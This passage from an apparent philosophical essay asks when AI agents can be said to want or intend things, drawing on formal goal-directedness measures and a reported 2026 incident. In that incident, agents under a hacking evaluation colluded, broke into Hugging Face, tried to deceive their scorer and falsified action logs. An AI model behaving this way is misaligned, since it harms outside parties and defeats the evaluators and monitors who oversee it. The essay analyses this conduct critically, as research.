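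How consistent a believer has to be is partly an empirical question and partly a question about what "belief" means. Smolin and Wilder can measure how well one number predicts a model's decisions, but not how well it must predict them to count as a belief. Comparing models with people would help, because a standard that the nurse fails would be too strict.

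## When is it right to say that an AI agent wanted or intended something?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a language model that worked through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI, which had made them, was testing their hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. To pass, an agent had to obtain a secret code, or "flag", by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat, which led to the break-in.

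According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. A month later METR, which evaluates AI systems, disagreed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the program that marked their work operated.

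The break-in fits both explanations. METR chose between them largely on the basis of the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that such models write out before they act. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, confirms in a summary with the same title that they looked there for the agents' reasons for joining. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or passwords. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It also found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer.

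The agents' earlier actions also support METR's conclusion. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and many were sure that their own task had no legitimate solution, so they had little use for an answer key. Before the break-in, they had also spent most of their joint effort on ways to fool the scorer.

They did so because they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. Their false belief about the scorer therefore explains why they spent days trying to deceive it. The real scorer can't explain this, just as an empty drawer can't explain the pill robot's trip. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’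 behavior, reasoning* said the mistake was reasonable, because the published version of the test does contain such a check.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation by comparing two ways of describing a system from its behaviour alone. A *device* description states which output follows each input, while an *agent* description states a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best serves it.

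Let *x* be everything the system has sensed and *y* everything it has done. *M_g*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that behaviour according to all the agent descriptions, averaged by how plausible each was to begin with, and *M_d*(*y* | *x*) is the same for the device descriptions. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M_g*(*y* | *x*) / (*M_g*(*y* | *x*) + *M_d*(*y* | *x*))

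They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid of walls and coloured balloons. Each agent description gave the triangle a desire to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. The device descriptions were rules, such as "follow the wall", that determined its next move from its last move and what was in front of it. With four possible last moves and six kinds of thing in front, a rule has to cover 24 situations. Four moves are possible in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules.

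Suppose we compare two descriptions of the pill robot after it has made three trips. Each of its drawer choices had a probability of 0.9 if "it seeks the pills" and 0.1 if "it picks one of the ten drawers at random". The three choices together are therefore 0.9³/0.1³, or 729, times as probable under the first description as under the second. If both descriptions were equally likely at the start, the first now has a probability of about 99.9%.

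A third description, "It goes wherever its camera last saw the pills", also gives each choice a probability of 0.9, so the ratio between it and "it seeks the pills" is 0.729 to 0.729, or 1. The trips are strong evidence against random choice, but they don't favour either of these two descriptions over the other. Another thousand trips would not help if both descriptions predicted the same drawer every time.

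A situation in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour would help, as the hologram did for the blue-minimizing robot. A nurse could tell the pill robot that she has moved the pills to the fourth drawer. "It seeks the pills" predicts that the robot will go to the fourth drawer, while the camera rule predicts that it will go to the old one. Assume that each description gives its predicted drawer a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. If the robot goes to the fourth drawer, that result had a probability of 0.9 under "it seeks the pills" and about 0.011 under the camera rule, so this one trip favours the goal by 81 to 1.

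Someone who prefers the device description could add "or wherever a nurse last said they were", and the two descriptions would again predict the trip equally well, but the rule would be longer. Under one weighting that Orseau and colleagues consider, a device description ℓ bits long has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so adding ten bits makes it 1,024 times less plausible. If the robot also looks for keys, asks for help and finds its way around beds, the rule will need one addition after another, while "it seeks the pills" stays much the same. This is close to a quantitative version of Bennett's unity condition.

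Orseau and colleagues point out that a thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches on when it's cold" and "it keeps the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. They contrast it with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose neural network can play at a high level just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. By this test, a system can look very much like an agent without containing anything a representationalist would recognise as a plan.

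If the device descriptions include every possible computer program, the test can also provide only a limited amount of evidence for an agent, however long we watch. One of those programs will be "work out which action best serves this goal, and do it". Spelling out how to plan takes a fixed number of bits, and after that the program can match any agent description. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then almost anything might look like an agent, unless they also penalised agent descriptions for the time planning takes. They call the resulting probability subjective, and it does depend on such choices.

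For a dispositionalist, a robot can be both a device that plans and an agent. Only someone who thinks that wanting requires a particular kind of mechanism has to choose between the two descriptions, and observing more of the robot's trips can't settle that choice.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, gives a score instead of a choice between two labels. The score is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single choice among *n* options, we can write it as

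max_β E[log π_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is what the system does, and E is the average over the situations the system meets. The term π_β(*a* | *s*) is the probability that an agent pursuing the goal imperfectly would do *a* in situation *s*. It is proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is how well the action serves the goal, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. We use whichever β predicts the system best.

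If the pill robot goes to the right one of ten drawers on 98% of its trips, it scores about 3.12 bits per trip, out of a possible 3.32. A robot that picks drawers at random scores zero. We saved the same 3.12 bits per trip when we used the rule "it goes where it last saw the pills" to shorten the list of destinations, so the score is one way to measure one of Dennett's real patterns.

A system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence, so the pill robot can't have the goal of keeping the rain off. But any behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so a robot stuck spinning on the spot would score highly for the goal of spinning. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting us restrict goals to outcomes, such as where the pills end up, and leave out the robot's own movements.

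A robot that follows the camera rule would still score 3.12, because the measure compares its behaviour with acting at random rather than with a simple mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states, which would take more than its behaviour into account.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues asked whether language models use their abilities. A model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be trying. The researchers gave models tasks with blocks and separately tested the skills involved, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan. They then compared each model's performance with what its skills would have allowed. For instance, a model might measure a block accurately when that is the whole task, but take only one rough measurement when it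 has to build a tower. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully, and encouraging them made only a moderate difference.

The agents of July 2026 seem to have tried much harder, but not always at the task they had. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail ExploitGym, because the results would help other agents cheat. They would score low on pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them, although they were pursuing *something* with determination.

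It is hard to say why these agents agreed to sacrifice their runs. METR describes them as altruistic, and some of them used the word themselves. But one wrote that its own chances were "maybe already near zero", and another wrote that it "should obey collective". METR also heard from a researcher that the agents' training had included some collaboration, so they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. An agent would make the same sacrifice whether it wanted to help, had nothing to lose or was following orders. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask an agent that still had a good chance of passing to sacrifice its run, without making the request sound like an order.

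### A lesson from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers were too quick to use mental terms for AI systems in studies of *scheming*, in which a system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't share. They compared these studies to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that many of Nim's signs were responses to what his teachers had just signed.

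Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming had similar faults. In their view, researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, lacked a clear theory of what they were testing for, and readily attributed human traits to machines. They wanted better experiments, but did not claim that AI systems can't scheme.

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that AI systems which cheat on tests "are aware" that users don't want them to, and cheat anyway. It would be more cautious to say that the systems produced text describing the cheating as unwanted.

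One reply is that the cautious version leaves out whether the system knew the rules, which is useful for developers to know. Explaining the rules should stop a system that cheats because it doesn't know them, but probably won't stop one that knows them and ignores them. Calling a system "aware" of them need not imply consciousness any more than Schwitzgebel's belief\* does. METR also wants investigators of serious incidents to find out what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. They could hardly do this if they described only the agents' text and commands, because hundreds of agents typed quite different commands for what seems to have been the same purpose.

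This is a good defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't address the complaint about evidence. METR's investigation of the break-in went well beyond anecdotes, covering about 1,300 transcripts, but its figures on motives come only from agents that joined. To show that interest in the scorer explains why they joined, we would also need to know how common that interest was among agents that stayed out. It may have been just as common among them, because most of the agents had been working on the scorer for days. There were also few agents that stayed out to compare with those that joined. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

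### Can we trust what the agents wrote?

An agent's written reasoning can influence its decisions as well as report them, because the model reads its own text as it continues. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the other agents for their consent. When one of them objected, it wrote "do not email" and seems to have dropped the idea. If those words helped to stop it, they functioned as an intention, as a step in the planner's plan does.

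The agents also wrote openly about cheating and how to conceal it. Yet they were learning to falsify the record of their actions, by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR found false entries like this in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the ones it found were small and obvious tests. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. A model that hasn't been rewarded or punished for what it writes there has had less reason to learn to disguise it.

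In this case, the agents' words may have been more reliable than the log of their actions, even though we usually trust what people do more than what they say about their motives.

What the agents wrote also bears on what they intended. A false record can mislead anyone who reads it, including METR's investigators. But when the agents discussed altering their transcripts, they wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. If this is right, they intended to mislead the scorer, and misleading people would have been a side effect. An agent that only wanted to fool the scorer should stop altering its transcript once it learned that the scorer would never read it, whereas an agent that wanted to fool people should carry on.

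However, written reasoning should be treated with caution, partly because it can leave things out. *Reasoning Theater* found that, on easy questions, a model's final answer could often be predicted from its activations well before it could be predicted from its written reasoning. Some things the agents wrote also had little effect on what they did. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and a few wondered whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged the problem and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

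Other agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, but hoped to find something interesting and share it. METR's question about whether they wanted the scorer or the solutions may have no answer for these agents, because they had not formed an intention that specific.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious change a harmless description. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also worried that when many agents work together, no single transcript may show what they are jointly doing.

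Researchers could use internal evidence to check what the agents wanted without relying on their honesty. Using the same methods as for beliefs, they could look for a pattern of activations that distinguishes agents seeking information about the scorer from agents seeking solutions, then change that pattern in one agent and see whether it opened different files. If it did, they would have found something that functioned as a desire. If it gave different reasons but opened the same files, its stated reasons probably had little to do with what it did. For now, outside researchers can't try this on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted research access to it.

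### Is an explanation we can't do without true?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a different reason for thinking that some AI systems really have beliefs and goals. Dennett held that being an agent just is being predictable from the intentional stance. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. List argues that if we need beliefs and goals to explain what a system does, that is evidence that it has them, just as we believe in gravity because it explains how things move.

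*Grokking the Intentional Stance* draws a different lesson from Dennett's work. It recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat an AI system as an agent, given the information we have, instead of asking whether it is one. The two approaches differ when our information improves. If researchers found a simple mechanical rule that predicted everything OpenAI's model did, it would make less sense to treat the model as an agent. For List, we would have lost some of our evidence that it was an agent, but the model itself would not have changed.

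List considers the objection that his argument counts too many things as choice-making agents. A chess computer picks the move that scores best, which looks like choosing to reach a goal, but we could also describe it as a machine with a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. List accepts that when such a description works just as well, we shouldn't treat the machine as a choice-making agent, and he excludes both chess computers and thermostats.

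The chess computer is harder to exclude than the thermostat. In a footnote, List grants that if we can state the computer's fixed rule only by mentioning how it scores positions, we may not have eliminated the goal. Stating the rule without the scores might require a list of positions and moves too long for anyone to write. The device that plans raises the same problem.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what makes an explanation indispensable. List suggests that an AI system may qualify if it is so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible". But what is feasible depends on our computers and how much effort we are willing to make, as McCarthy recognised when he called his own reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines epistemological. The difficulty of explaining a system in other ways is not a reason to believe that it really wants or intends anything.

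List has a better argument elsewhere in the paper, where he explains what it takes for a mental state to cause an action. He requires that the agent would not have acted as it did without that state, and that it would have acted the same way in other similar circumstances with it. A complete description of a network's activations usually fails the first condition, because the agent would have done the same thing if a few of the numbers had been slightly different. The agent's goal can meet both conditions, so identifying it shows what the action depended on, which a full list of activations would not do even if we had time to read it.

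By this standard, METR's claim about what the agents wanted is still unproven. Most of the agents that were interested in the scorer joined the attack, as the second condition leads us to expect. The first condition requires that they would have stayed out if they had not wanted to know how the scorer worked. Three of the 100 agents joined without showing any such interest, so other things could also lead an agent to join. An experimenter could give a new group of agents the same impossible tasks and a full description of the scorer. If hardly any of them looked for a way into other companies' systems, that would be good evidence that METR was right about the motive. If they still looked for one, wanting to understand the scorer would be at most a small part of the explanation.
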